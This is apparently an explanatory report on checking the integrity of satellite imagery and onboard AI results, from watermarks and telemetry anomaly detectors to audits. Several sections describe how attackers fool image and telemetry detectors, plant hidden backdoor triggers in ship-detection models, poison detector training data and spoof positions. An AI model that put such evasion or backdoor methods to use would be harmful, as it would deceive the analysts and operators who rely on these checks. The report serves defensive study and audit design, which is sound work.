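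Google replied that it blocked harmful topics and that every generated image carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that its Gemini app and search tools could detect. The examples from AFP and Korda show that the blocking was weak. The watermark had already proved useful during the Iran war, when AFP found it in a fake image of an air strike (Dawn, *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US Iran war disinformation*). But Korda argued that casual viewers would not bother to check for it, and wrote that researchers had quickly disproved Google's assurance that viewers could check. A watermark also identifies only images from generators that add one, so its absence does not show that an image is real.

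On 31 July, Google removed the feature. It said professionals had found good uses for the feature, but people were sharing screenshots that appeared to break Google's rules. It also said it would work on stronger safeguards.

Tools like this would also make fakes more common, which would change how often a detector's results are right. If 1 image in 10 were fake instead of 1 in 1,000, 68% of the alarms in the earlier example would be right. But the detector would miss 500 fakes instead of 5, and about 1 in every 170 images it passed would be fake.

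### When forgers adapt

Detectors are still useful for the many images that have no signature. They work without the satellite operator's cooperation and can sort thousands of pictures for a person to review. Detectors that mark the suspicious region are especially helpful, because an analyst can check the shadows and edges there instead of relying on a score that nobody can explain. Abady and colleagues expect this to matter in court.

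A forger can also use the detector to find fakes that pass. If a public detector catches 95% of a model's fakes, a forger who generates different versions and tests each one will need about 20 attempts on average to find one that passes. A more skilled forger can calculate small changes that push an image's score towards "genuine". Abady and colleagues describe a detector for multi-band images that scored 100% in ordinary tests but was vulnerable to such changes. Its developers made it more resistant by adding altered images to its training data, though this protects best against the kinds of attack they thought of.

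Keeping a detector secret makes this harder, but it also prevents outsiders from measuring how often the detector is wrong. Detecting generated pixels also doesn't show whether someone used them dishonestly. Some legitimate software uses GANs to replace clouds with an estimate of the ground beneath. A detector would be correct to flag those pixels as generated, but the image still has integrity if the seller declared the step.

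When a detector flags an important image, the best response is to ask the seller for the original file and its processing history, or to look for another satellite's image of the same place. The original file should contain every band at full bit depth, so a forger who has prepared only a convincing colour screenshot would have to fake the rest.

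## Can telemetry or other sensors reveal tampered data?

If somebody alters an image on the satellite, the seller's original file is false too, and a careful edit may leave no traces for a forensic detector to find. The user then needs evidence from outside the image. One source is telemetry, the readings a spacecraft sends about its own temperature, power and orientation. Software that edits images uses power and heats the processor. Turning the spacecraft, as the Thales team did with OPS-SAT, changes the speed of its reaction wheels, the motorized flywheels that control where it points. Another source is a different sensor that observed the same place.

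### Predicting the next reading

The usual automatic check on telemetry is a fixed limit, such as an alarm when the processor gets hotter than 60°C. Engineers mostly find subtler problems by hand, according to *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024). A trained detector instead learns how readings normally change. *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (Allegrini and Pompei, 2026) outlines an approach in which a model predicts the next reading, and a large gap between the predicted and actual readings counts as an anomaly.

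Suppose the processor's temperature was 30.0, 30.5 and 31.0°C over the last three minutes. A very simple model assumes the rise will continue and predicts 31.5°C. The alarm threshold is a prediction error of 0.4°C.

- If the next reading is 31.6°C, the error is 0.1°C and nothing happens.
- If it is 33.0°C, the error is 1.5°C and the detector raises an alarm, although 33°C is far below the fixed limit.

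The threshold depends on the errors the model makes when nothing is wrong. If 98% of those errors are below 0.4°C, a threshold of 0.4°C will raise false alarms on the other 2% of readings. With one reading a minute, that is about 29 false alarms a day from a single sensor, and a satellite may have thousands of sensors.

*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that sets its threshold by fitting a curve to the largest 2% of errors and estimating the level that only 1% should exceed. In the example, if the largest 2% are the errors above 0.4°C, and they exceed it by 0.1°C on average and follow an exponential curve, half of them will be above 0.47°C, so the threshold should move towards that value. The detector retrains every month on the previous month's data, changes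 the threshold by at most 5% each time, and merges alarms less than six hours apart.

### Scores on real telemetry

Kotowski and colleagues built the main public benchmark from the telemetry of two ESA missions, which engineers and machine learning specialists labelled by hand. Mission 1 has 118 anomalies and 78 rare but normal events, such as planned manoeuvres, over 14 years. Mission 2 has 31 anomalies and 613 rare normal events over three and a half years.

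The benchmark's main score, F0.5, combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of events the detector catches. It gives more weight to the share of correct alarms because engineers have to investigate every alarm. It also penalizes detectors that flag a lot of normal time. A perfect detector would score 1.

Scores have risen a great deal since 2024, but they vary between missions. In *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026), Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues report that their best model for Mission 1 scored 0.781 on that mission but only 0.172 on Mission 2, where another model did better. In a public ESA challenge based on Mission 1, Allegrini and Pompei came first on the part of the test that competitors could see during the contest, with 0.931, and third on the hidden part, with 0.853.

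| Detector | Mission 1 | Mission 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best standard algorithm for each mission, Kotowski and colleagues | 0.061 | 0.241 |
| Best model for each mission, Nguyen and colleagues | 0.781 | 0.279 |
| Alcarria and colleagues | 0.700 | 0.698 |
| Industrial system cited by Alcarria and colleagues | 0.424 | 0.882 |
| Allegrini and Pompei, hidden part of the challenge | 0.853 | – |

Readers cannot use the table to rank the detectors, because the studies divided the data differently and Nguyen and colleagues left out the penalty for flagging normal periods. The challenge also counted flags on rare normal events as correct detections, so a high score there does not mean that a detector can distinguish a fault from a planned manoeuvre.

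Alcarria and colleagues' detector needs no labelled examples, which makes it more practical for a new satellite. It caught 41% of events on Mission 1 and flagged 2.3% of normal readings. On Mission 2, it caught 62% but flagged 20% of normal readings, equivalent to nearly five hours a day.

Detectors of this kind can still help operators. The Aerospace Corporation, a US non-profit research organization, reports that its system has given early alerts on several US weather satellites. But the ESA benchmark contains faults and routine events, not labelled attacks. The same is true of a second public dataset, from OPS-SAT, on which *The OPS-SAT benchmark for detecting anomalies in satellite telemetry* (Ruszczak, Kotowski and colleagues, 2024) tests 30 algorithms.

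### Training on simulated attacks

Operators have published little telemetry from satellites under attack, so developers simulate it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Building Tools to Detect Cyberattacks on Satellites* describes a US project called Cyber Resilience On-Orbit. The company BigBear.ai used a digital model of a wildfire-detection satellite to produce 1.2 million rows of data, covering both normal operation and attacks on the battery and a reaction wheel.

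The developers want to detect an attack on one part of the satellite from readings that other parts produce. For example, if a compromised reaction wheel reports a normal speed, the star tracker, a camera that determines the satellite's orientation from the stars, may still show the satellite turning. The design is sensible, but the developers chose attacks that would create "telemetric noise". The article gives no detection rates, and even a high rate on such attacks would be weak evidence that the system could detect an intruder who quietly edits images.

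In *Temporal and Multimodal Deep Learning for Cyberattack Detection in LEO Satellite Systems*, Stein, Francia and colleagues (2026) measured how much detection results depend on the test. Their data combines real sensor readings with simulated orbits and six kinds of attack, including jamming and replay. They averaged the F1 scores for normal operation and each kind of attack.

One model scored 92% when the data was split at random, but this put neighbouring moments of the same attack in both the training and test data. The score fell to 82% when each attack was kept entirely in one or the other. On satellites absent from the training data, scores ranged from 15% to 90%, depending on the model and the satellite.

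Nearly all the useful information came from the radio link. With only hardware readings, such as power and magnetic field, the two models scored 6% and 9%, which is worse than the score of about 10% from labelling every reading "normal". This is unsurprising because the attacks targeted communications, but it means the study offers no evidence that power readings can reveal an altered image.

*Towards Resilient Intrusion Detection in CubeSats*, a 2026 review of security for very small satellites, raises a related doubt about a detector with F1 scores of 88% to nearly 100%, because its developers trained part of it on drone data.

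### An intruder who keeps readings normal

Unlike a fault, an intruder may deliberately keep false telemetry below the alarm threshold. Suppose a detector predicts a satellite's pointing angle from its recent reports and raises an alarm when the next report differs from the prediction by more than 0.05 degrees. An intruder could make the reported angle drift from the true one by 0.01 degrees a minute without triggering the alarm. After an hour, the report would be wrong by 0.6 degrees, and from an altitude of 550 km, the camera would be pointing at a place almost 6 km from the one on the image's label.

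Research on other systems supports this concern. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) includes a water tank example in which an attack does significant harm without crossing the alarm threshold. In tests on a surgical robot, *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026) found that a deviation of less than a millimetre could be detected if it occurred suddenly but missed if it was spread over time. Only comparison with an external reference revealed very slow drift. In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) found more generally that, in power grids, the size of the error cannot reliably distinguish false readings from real ones if the false readings are consistent with the laws of physics.

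An intruder may also falsify the telemetry itself. *Silent Subversion* (Vanlyssel, Roman and Anwar, 2026) reports that, in a NASA simulator, ground software accepted forged sensor readings as genuine. The paper recommends checking the reported attitude against orbit models and other sensors. A motion sensor inside a sealed signing device would help, because the intruder could not easily change its readings.

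Some attacks leave ground operators with no evidence to examine. The Aerospace Corporation's *Houston We Have Intrusion* (2026) points out that an attack may happen while the satellite is out of contact, and that the satellite may never send down the readings that would reveal it.

Attackers can also target the detector itself. SPARTA, the Aerospace Corporation's public catalogue of attacks on spacecraft, includes poisoning training data so that a detector treats an attack as normal. Monthly retraining carries a similar risk, because an intruder's gradual changes become part of the data the detector learns from. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes an ESA competition to find hidden triggers in the forecasting models that such detectors use.

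An alarm is therefore a good reason to examine the images taken around that time, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that they are genuine. Editing one ship out of an image may take so little computing that even telemetry nobody has falsified would look normal.

### The military site under copied trees

Comparing an image with one from an independent source can reveal tampering without relying on the satellite's own telemetry. In August 2026, the Finnish broadcaster Yle reported that Yandex Maps, a Russian map service, showed copied squares of forest over a military site near St Petersburg. According to *OSINT Field Notes #13*, an investigator's newsletter (Strick, 2026), other providers' images showed buildings and paved areas in the same place.

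The repeated squares made this edit easy to spot. Strick warns that a less repetitive edit, perhaps made with generative AI, could have been harder to identify from the image alone. Comparison with an image showing the buildings would still have exposed it, however realistic the forest looked.

When two sources disagree, the user may need a third. Strick gives the example of a military area in Yongsan, Seoul, where Naver Maps showed copied forest. Google Earth blurred the area, but an archive of images from the mapping company Esri showed buildings and roads.

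Purchased images can also be altered in this way. In 2013, Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported that he had bought an aerial image of Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands in which trees, fields and invented roads replaced a weapons storage area.

### Sun angle, orbit position and calibration sites

A user with only one image can still check whether it matches its stated time and place. Published orbit data shows whether the satellite could have imaged the place at that time, and from which direction. If the satellite passed 200 km east of a 50-metre tower at an altitude of 550 km, the tower should appear to lean about 20 metres to the west. A tower leaning east would mean the image came from a different pass. The length of the shadows must also match the sun's height at the stated time.

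A careful forger can pass both the shadow check and the track check with an old image. Suppose a satellite repeats the same track every 10 days, always at the same time of day. An image from one year earlier would have the right shadows but the wrong track, because 365 is not a multiple of 10. An image from 360 days earlier would match the track, and the sun's height would differ by at most about 2 degrees. With the sun at about 45 degrees, that changes the shadow of a 20-metre building by only about 1.4 metres, or less than three pixels at 50 cm per pixel.

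Calibration sites provide a check on brightness. These are large, even surfaces, such as dry lake beds, where ground instruments measure how much sunlight the surface reflects. If the instruments measure 30% and the satellite's data gives 33% after correction for the atmosphere, the satellite's values are 10% too high.

Comparing images of a calibration site with the site's known values can expose a false calibration table, which SPARTA lists as a way to distort a whole series of images while each one looks routine. An ageing sensor could cause the same mismatch, so the operator would have to determine the cause. The comparison would not reveal an intruder who alters only images of one harbour, because the images of the calibration site would still be correct.

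### When comparison fails

Comparison worked near St Petersburg partly because buildings do not move. A ship at 15 knots covers about 28 km in an hour. If another satellite passes an hour later, the ship could be anywhere in an area of roughly 2,400 square kilometres, or it could have entered port. Its absence from the second image would not show that somebody had added it to the first.

Differences in resolution cause similar problems. A 12-metre fishing boat is 24 pixels long in an image with 50 cm pixels but only about one pixel long in a Sentinel-2 image, where it is easy to miss. Radar can detect ships through cloud and at night, but a radar image looks so different from a photograph that a user cannot compare them pixel by pixel.

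Sometimes only one sensor sees an event, because a missile launch or small fire may be over before another satellite arrives. The user can then look for lasting traces, such as burnt ground, but a ship that has sailed away leaves no traces to find.

Agreement between sources can be misleading when they are not independent. Two map services may buy their images from the same satellite company, so an edit made before the sale would appear on both. If the cars, clouds and shadows are in identical positions, both are probably showing the same original image, and the user has only one source.

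Images from different satellites can also share a processing step. Suppose two satellites each use a ship detector that misses 17% of vessels, like the one Goudemant and colleagues tested. If the detectors' mistakes were unrelated, only about 3% of vessels would escape both. If both satellites ran the same model, up to 17% could escape both. If somebody had altered that model to ignore a particular ship, both satellites would miss it.

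## Can every check pass and the answer still be wrong?

An altered model is only one way a report can pass every check and still be false. Suppose a satellite reports "no ships in this harbour". A device beside the camera signed the image, a chip attested the software, and a valid proof of inference links the image to the model's empty list of ships. If the keys are secret, the chips are sound and the mathematics holds, the user knows the following:

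| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The signing device received this image and these time and position readings, and nobody has changed them since | Whether the readings are right, and whether somebody staged the scene |
| Remote attestation | The satellite loaded the declared software and model weights | Whether that model can find ships in this harbour |
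| Proof of inference | The declared model, applied to the signed image, gives an empty list | Whether an empty list means an empty harbour |

The user still needs to know three things that cryptography cannot establish: that nobody disguised the ships, that the satellite was at its recorded position, and that the model recognizes ships in such conditions.

### Paint, tyres and decoys

British intelligence reports that Russia's Black Sea Fleet has painted the bows and sterns of its warships black, which probably makes them look smaller (Ukrainska Pravda, *UK Defence Intelligence reports on Russia's failed attempts to disguise aircraft*, 2024). Russian forces have also painted silhouettes of ships on quays and of aircraft at nine air bases. The British analysts thought these measures were unlikely to reduce losses much.

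A painted silhouette could still mislead a detector into listing an extra ship, and a disguise could make it miss one. Russian crews have also laid car tyres on the wings of bombers. The Defense Post quotes Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, as saying this makes it hard for many computer vision models to recognize a plane, but the article gives no measurements.

Another sensor or a later image can expose some of these tricks. RBC-Ukraine points out that radar can help show that a painted aircraft is flat. The Aviationist's *Russian Helicopters Land On Painted Decoy Fighter Silhouettes Undermining Deception Attempt* (2024) describes painted jets that were later exposed when helicopters parked on top of them.

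Decoys can fool radar too. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes cheap Russian drones made of foam or wood that carry a special lens to make their radar echo resemble an armed drone's. Maurin, whose company makes decoys, wants armies to aim deception at automated classifiers, but acknowledges that he has not observed its effect on them. He also expects a system trained on confirmed examples to recognize a known decoy. On a satellite, that protection begins only when the operator uploads the retrained model.

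### Patterns computed to fool a detector

A printed pattern can, in principle, hide an object from a model while people still see it, whereas a net over a ship hides it from both. To design a pattern for a car's roof, an attacker starts with a copy of the detector and a picture of the car. Software divides the roof into small squares and adjusts all their colours together, rerunning the detector thousands of times to find colours that lower the car's score.

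These patterns work well when a computer pastes them into an image. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports a test in which patterns around a car cut its detection score by up to 86% on average, and patterns on its roof by up to 73%. A random pattern on the roof cut the score by 29%, so part of the effect came from simply covering the car.

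Printed patterns were less reliable. When Woo and Lee photographed real cars from about 40 metres up, roof patterns cut the score to between 20% and 34% of normal, but patterns around the car cut it to 43% in one test and only 75% in another. From a drone at about 60 metres, one roof pattern in direct sun also cut the score to only 75% of normal.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fixed patterns 4 feet (1.2 metres) wide to the roof of a Jeep, laid others on the ground, and filmed them in the California desert, mostly from 400 feet. They found no frame in which a pattern worked. They suspect that size was the main problem. In the digital images, one pattern had been the equivalent of 48 metres wide, 40 times the width of the printed version. In one digital example, shrinking a pattern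 by about a tenth removed its effect.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, also found that distance matters. In 69% of simulated cases from 19–30 metres, a roof decal defeated a model that marks vehicle pixels, but from 50–63 metres it did so in only 3.6%. They then photographed printed decals on model cars at equivalent distances, and the decals failed to fool a detector in all 21 trials. The true success rate could still be as high as 13%, because a decal that worked 13% of the time would fail all 21 trials about 5% of the time. The failure was unsurprising, since the decals had barely affected detectors in simulation either.

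For a satellite, the size of a pixel on the ground matters more than the distance. A 2-metre decal is only 4 pixels wide in an image with 50 cm pixels, too few for a detailed pattern. A ship's 100-metre deck is 200 pixels long, so the poor results for cars may not apply to ships. *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation* (2025) notes that researchers have paid less attention to physical attacks on ship detectors.

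*When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tested hull patterns meant to hide uncrewed boats from camera-based detectors. An attacker with full access to the detector could hide 6 of 33 boats from one model and 8 of 35 from another. Against a model the attacker had not seen, the success rate fell to between 5% and 8%. The study assumes, but did not test, that a boat hidden from the camera would still appear on radar and that the mismatch would raise an alarm.

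Attacks succeed less often against an unfamiliar model, which is another reason for operators to keep the weights secret. Without the weights, attackers have no copy to test their attacks on.

### Painting a false cloud

An attacker can also target the software that decides which images to keep. In *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector*, Du, Law and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the cloud filter designed for PhiSat-1, an ESA satellite that sends only clear images to the ground. They measured 80 exterior paints and calculated a pattern of paint mixtures that the filter would mistake for cloud.

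The researchers tested the pattern on 400 scenes that the filter had correctly labelled clear. With the pattern added, the filter accepted only 12% to 37% of them, depending on how easy the pattern was to paint and how well it blended into the landscape. This was a simulation, because a real pattern would have to cover about 4 square kilometres. Four to six smaller patches were much less effective, and the filter still accepted 62% to 87%.

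A satellite fooled this way would delete the image of the harbour before the ship detector ran. Both "no ships" and "no clear view" produce an empty list, so the satellite's report should distinguish between them.

The best defence in the test was to use more of the camera's 13 spectral bands. The original filter used 3 bands and accepted 19% of the scenes with one type of pattern. A version that used all 13 accepted 96%, even though Du and colleagues designed a new pattern against it. Doubling the model's size without adding bands raised the acceptance rate to 38% at most.

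### False positions and radar interference

Satellites often get their time and position from navigation systems such as GPS. SPARTA lists false navigation signals and tampering with a spacecraft's clock among possible attacks. Suppose a false signal shifts the reported position by 5 km, so that the camera photographs open sea while the satellite records the harbour's coordinates. If the signing device relies on the same receiver, it signs the wrong coordinates. The detector then correctly finds no ships in the picture, and the system reports the harbour as empty without having photographed it.

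An independent clock and orbit data from ground tracking can reveal such a shift. Onboard software could also match the coastline in the image to a stored map, though this would not work far out at sea. SPARTA gives no success rates for the attack or for these defences.

Radar satellites build images from the echoes of radio pulses they send out, so other transmitters on the same frequencies can interfere. Ground radars and other radar satellites can leave bright strips across an image, according to *RFI Removal from SAR Imagery via Sparse Parametric Estimation of LFM Interferences* (2025).

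How much software can repair depends on the strength of the interference. Suppose a receiver cannot record values above 127 and a ship's echo adds 40.

- If the interference is 60, the receiver records 60 without the ship and 100 with it. Software that estimates the interference can subtract 60 and recover the ship.
- If the interference is 150, the receiver records 127 either way. The echo is lost.

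The 2025 removal method cleaned several severely affected images from Europe's Sentinel-1 radar satellites. The second case, called saturation, also happens in practice. *Precise Representation Model of SAR Saturated Interference* (2025) cites a report of it on the radar satellite LT-1. A signature on saturated data is valid because the receiver did record those values. The software should therefore mark saturated areas as unknown rather than empty.

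### A model with a hidden trigger

Even when the image is perfect, the answer can be wrong because somebody planted a rule in the model during training. Suppose a contractor adds training pictures of ships with a white cross on the deck but doesn't label those ships. The model learns to find ordinary ships and ignore any with a cross. *BadDet* (2022) calls this an "object disappearance attack".

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the rule. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) reports that poisoning a modest share of the training images can make a trigger work very reliably without reducing accuracy on normal images. The satellite would still attest that it had loaded exactly the approved model, and the proof would show that the model had run correctly, even though its answer was false.

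Some backdoor triggers are invisible. *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022) blends one into the broad, gradual variations of an image and reports high success rates on four remote sensing datasets. Somebody has to alter the image file to activate this kind of trigger, so a signature made at capture would help. A signature would not help against a cross painted on a real deck, because the original image would already contain the cross.

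The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme called TrojAI to find such triggers in finished models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe two main methods in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*.

- Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in the model's weights. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has similar models for comparison, but much less well on large ones.
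- Trigger inversion searches for a pattern that makes the model change its answers. If a small cross makes ships vanish from hundreds of different images, the model probably has a hidden trigger. This takes far more computation but was arguably the more successful method.

Triggers vary in strength. In a competition described in the report, organizers planted 16 triggers in one image-recognition model. Small patches and changes of visual style worked 82% to 100% of the time, while everyday objects such as a fork or an apple worked 18% to 43%.

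A test can reduce the risk without removing it. Suppose 1 in 100 models from outside suppliers has a trigger, and a test catches 80% of those and wrongly rejects 5% of clean ones. About 1 in 470 of the models that pass still has a trigger. Reese and colleagues found that nobody can yet remove a known trigger and be certain that the model is clean, so an operator should replace a suspect model if possible, ideally before launch. Kaczmarek (2025) explains in *AI cybersecurity* that slow radio links and the risk of a failed update make later changes harder.

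### Honest mistakes

A model can develop a similar weakness without an attacker. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that always associates cows with grass. A ship detector trained mostly on moving ships might likewise learn to look for wakes, and so miss ships at anchor.

Unfamiliar conditions also cause errors. On car images with no misleading pattern, Woo and Lee's detector had an accuracy score of 56% in ordinary conditions and 34% in simulated weather such as fog, rain and snow. In the desert test by Hartnett and colleagues, a model trained on satellite images labelled the Jeep a "haul truck" and, in one close-up, a building.

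Even a normal error rate can make a "no ships" report doubtful. Goudemant and colleagues tested a detector that missed 17% of vessels. If a similar detector monitored a small harbour that contains one vessel on half of all days, and raised no false alarms, its 200 daily reports would divide as follows.

- On the 100 days with a vessel, the detector finds it 83 times and reports "no ships" 17 times.
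- On the 100 empty days, it reports "no ships" every time.
- Of the 117 reports of "no ships", 17 are false, or about 1 in 7.

All 117 could have valid signatures, attestations and proofs. The satellite could help the user judge the risk by sending a calibrated probability with each report. About 85% of the harbours given an 85% probability of being empty should then be empty. The operator can check past reports against what was there and correct the probabilities if they are too high or too low. But a correction based on clear summer images may be wrong in winter fog.

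The operator therefore has to keep measuring, for example by comparing the detector's lists with the positions that many ships broadcast by radio. Of 100 ships known to be in view, the detector should miss about 17. If it misses 30, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the operator should warn users and look for the cause. This comparison provides little information about how well the detector finds ships that switch off their transmitters, which may be the ones a user most wants to find.

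### What the checks are still worth

Proofs are useful even though the answer can still be wrong, partly because the checks remove some of the easiest ways to cheat. Without them, someone with access to the satellite or ground station can delete a ship from a list in seconds. Someone trying to get past the checks has to disguise a real ship, deceive the instrument or plant a trigger in the model before anyone approves it, and each of these can leave evidence outside the file.

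The checks also make test results more useful. A laboratory can measure how often a model misses ships, but the result helps a user only if the satellite ran that same model. Attestation or a proof of inference establishes that it did, so the user can apply the laboratory's 17% miss rate to the report, provided the test images resemble the harbour.

Sellers should claim only what the checks can support, such as "model 4.2 found no ships in this image", not "verified: no ships". If engineers later discover a trigger in model 4.2, the operator can use the signed records to identify and withdraw every report the model produced.

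## What can be checked when raw data never reaches the ground?

An operator who finds a flaw in a ship detector can withdraw its old reports, but cannot run a better detector on images the satellite has already deleted. Satellites delete images without sending them to the ground mainly because their cameras produce data faster than their radios can transmit it.

### More data than the radio can carry

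*OrbitChain* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites generates about 2.7 TB a day, while its five ground stations can receive only 1 TB. At about 14 orbits a day, the satellite captures roughly 190 GB per orbit and the stations can receive roughly 70 GB.

The shortfall is probably smaller than it looks, because Sentinel-2 compresses its data before sending it. Goudemant and colleagues note that lossless compression typically shrinks satellite images by a factor of 2.5 to 3, which could eliminate the shortfall.

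Small satellites have much slower radios. Delgado-Rosa, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference*, assume a radio that sends up to 10 megabits per second and passes of 10 to 15 minutes over a ground station. A ten-minute pass would carry at most 750 MB, less than the 1.3 GB of one average scene in Goudemant and colleagues' study. *Trabant* (2025) calculates that even a camera with 10-metre pixels and three colours, imaging a strip only 2.6 km wide, would produce about 3 GB per orbit, more than one such pass could carry.

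### The cloud filter on Φ-Sat-1

ESA's experimental satellite Φ-Sat-1 was an early attempt to solve this problem with AI. According to ESA, it launched on 3 September 2020. Giuffrida, Fanucci and Meoni (2021), in *The Φ-Sat-1 mission*, describe it as the first official attempt to run a deep neural network on a dedicated AI chip aboard a satellite. The network was meant to detect clouds so that the satellite could discard cloudy images.

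*CloudScout* (2020), the paper that introduced the filter, sets the limit at 70% cloud. The satellite would discard a frame with 71% cloud even if the clear part showed the harbour a user wanted to see.

In tests before launch, the filter was right 92% of the time, with a false positive rate of 1%. A false positive is a usable image that the filter labels as cloudy. The new camera had not yet taken any pictures, so the developers trained and tested the filter on Sentinel-2 images altered to resemble the camera's output. The error rates on the camera's actual images could have been different.

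The mission required an overall accuracy of only 85% but allowed no more than 1.2% false positives, in which the filter mistakes clear ground for cloud. This was sensible because those images are discarded, so people on the ground can't see the mistake. They can see it when the filter mistakes cloud for clear ground, and that error only wastes some transmission time. To measure how often the filter discards clear images in orbit, operators have to send down some of the rejected images too.

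They also need rejected images to improve the filter. The developers planned to retrain it on images from the new camera. If they used only images the filter had accepted, the training data would contain none of the clear images it had wrongly discarded.

### Satellites that look for fires and aircraft

Newer satellites search for particular events. *Automating the Wildfire Detection and Scheduling Pipeline with Maneuverable Earth Observation Satellites* (2026) describes two groups of satellites built to find wildfires. The Google-backed FireSat project launched a prototype in March 2025 and plans 50 satellites. Its software compares each new image with the previous 1,000 images of the same place. The company OroraTech has eight small satellites that can detect fires on board.

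A quick alert is more useful to a fire crew than a full image several hours later. A crew that responds to a false alert will find no fire and can report the mistake, but if the satellite misses a fire, nobody receives anything to check.

An 8 kg aircraft-spotting satellite designed by Delgado-Rosa and colleagues goes further in deleting data. The camera writes its frames to temporary memory, where a detector examines them. If the detector finds an aircraft, the satellite keeps a small compressed picture with the position, time and confidence score. Otherwise, it overwrites the frame immediately. In one of the team's tests, the best confidence threshold was 0.78. At that setting, the satellite would overwrite a frame whose most likely aircraft scored 0.77. The team tested the detector on the ground and has not flown the satellite.

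### False reports and silent omissions

A false report contains something untrue, such as a ship that was never there, but the user has a file to compare with other evidence. A silent omission leaves out a ship, an image or a whole report without notice, so the user has no file to examine.

An undeclared omission is a failure of integrity even if every file the user receives is genuine. If a satellite takes 10,000 frames and one is dropped, the collection has been altered even though the remaining 9,999 frames are intact. Deleting cloudy frames under a published rule is different because the operator has declared the change. Deleting a clear frame breaks that rule, whether by mistake or on purpose.

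Designers can reduce omissions by accepting more false alarms. Goudemant and colleagues tested a ship detector for a satellite that sends a small picture of each detection. When they lowered the detector's confidence threshold from 0.30 to 0.10, the share of ships it missed fell from 24% to 17%, while false alarms rose from 17% to 28% of the data sent. This is often worthwhile because an analyst can dismiss a false alarm by looking at the picture.

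Another option is to send the whole scene but keep only the detected ships sharp. Goudemant and colleagues calculate that this would take about 100 MB per scene, or 8% of the original, if the background were compressed by a factor of 20. Ships that the detector missed would still be in the background, but they assumed this compression ratio without testing it on images, so it is unclear whether an analyst could still see a small boat.

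A satellite that cannot spare 100 MB can still send a hash-chain record for every frame, including those it deletes. Suppose each frame covers 30 km of ground along the satellite's path, and the satellite passes over the ground at 7.5 km per second. It has to take a frame every 4 seconds to avoid gaps, so ten minutes of imaging should produce 150 frames, and the user will notice if there are only 149 records. The records do not show whether a deletion was justified, so someone has to look at some of the deleted frames to check.

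### Images chosen without the model

Geng and colleagues propose that a satellite always set aside some images without consulting its model, and set aside more when the model's behaviour starts to look odd. They tested this in a simulation with 577 images of a California wildfire, 130 of which showed serious damage to buildings. The simulated satellite could send only 58 of the images. They arranged the images so that the model's rankings gradually got worse.

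Their method delivered 40 of the important images, compared with 35 for the next best method and 32 for the model on its own. Reserving a fixed share of the link for random images throughout delivered only 28, so random sampling can meaningfully reduce the number of important images delivered. The simulation covers one fire and an artificial order of images, so the lead of five images is weak evidence that the method would do better elsewhere.

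Samples like these can reveal unintentional errors, but a dishonest operator could pick harmless images and call them random. A user who distrusts the operator therefore has to choose which images are sampled.

### How a random audit could work

The user's choice of frames must be unpredictable at the time the satellite reports its results. Proposals for checking AI on the ground include similar audits. In *OVIG* (2026), for example, a company that trains a model commits to a record of the training before the protocol draws the parts that auditors will check. The satellite version below is an illustration, not a published design.

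- The satellite hashes each raw frame as soon as the camera produces it. It combines this hash with the model's result for the frame and builds a Merkle tree covering all the frames.
- It signs the tree's root and sends it to the ground with the number of frames.
- The user then picks frames at random and sends their numbers.
- The satellite returns each of those frames with its result and the hashes that link it to the root.
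- The user checks the hashes, reruns the model on the frame and compares the result with the one the satellite reported.

The commitment has to include the results as well as the frames. Otherwise, the operator could wait for the requests and correct only the results that the user was about to check.

With 10,000 frames, linking each frame to the root takes 14 hashes, because a 13-level tree holds only 8,192 frames and a 14-level tree holds up to 16,384. At 32 bytes per hash, that is 448 bytes per frame.

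Suppose the user requests 300 frames and 1% of the results are false. Each requested frame has a 99% chance of having a correct result, so the chance that all 300 do is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The audit therefore finds at least one false result about 95% of the time. If only one result is false, the chance of finding it is 300 in 10,000, or 3%.

| False results among 10,000 frames | Chance of finding at least one with 300 requests | With 1,000 requests |
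|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10% |
| 10 | 26% | 65% |
| 100 | 95% | More than 99.9% |

The audit is therefore likely to expose a model that often fails or an operator who often cheats, but unlikely to expose someone who hides one ship once. To have a 95% chance of finding a single false result, the user would have to request 9,500 frames.

An analyst can also use the sample to measure the model's own errors, which rerunning the same model would repeat. If the user draws 300 of the frames that a cloud filter rejected and an analyst finds none of them clear, the user can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the rejected frames were clear.

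### What the audit costs

The requests are easy to send. A list of 300 frame numbers takes up only about 600 bytes, and *Revisiting-Aware In-Orbit Edge Computing for Earth Observation* (2026) reports that links from the ground to a satellite typically carry tens to hundreds of kilobits per second.

The replies are much larger. If each frame is the size of one of Goudemant and colleagues' image tiles, 4.7 MB, 300 frames come to 1.4 GB. Lossless compression could reduce this to about 0.5 GB, which would take up most of a ten-minute pass at 10 megabits per second. Lossy compression would reduce the size further, but the user could no longer reproduce the hash.

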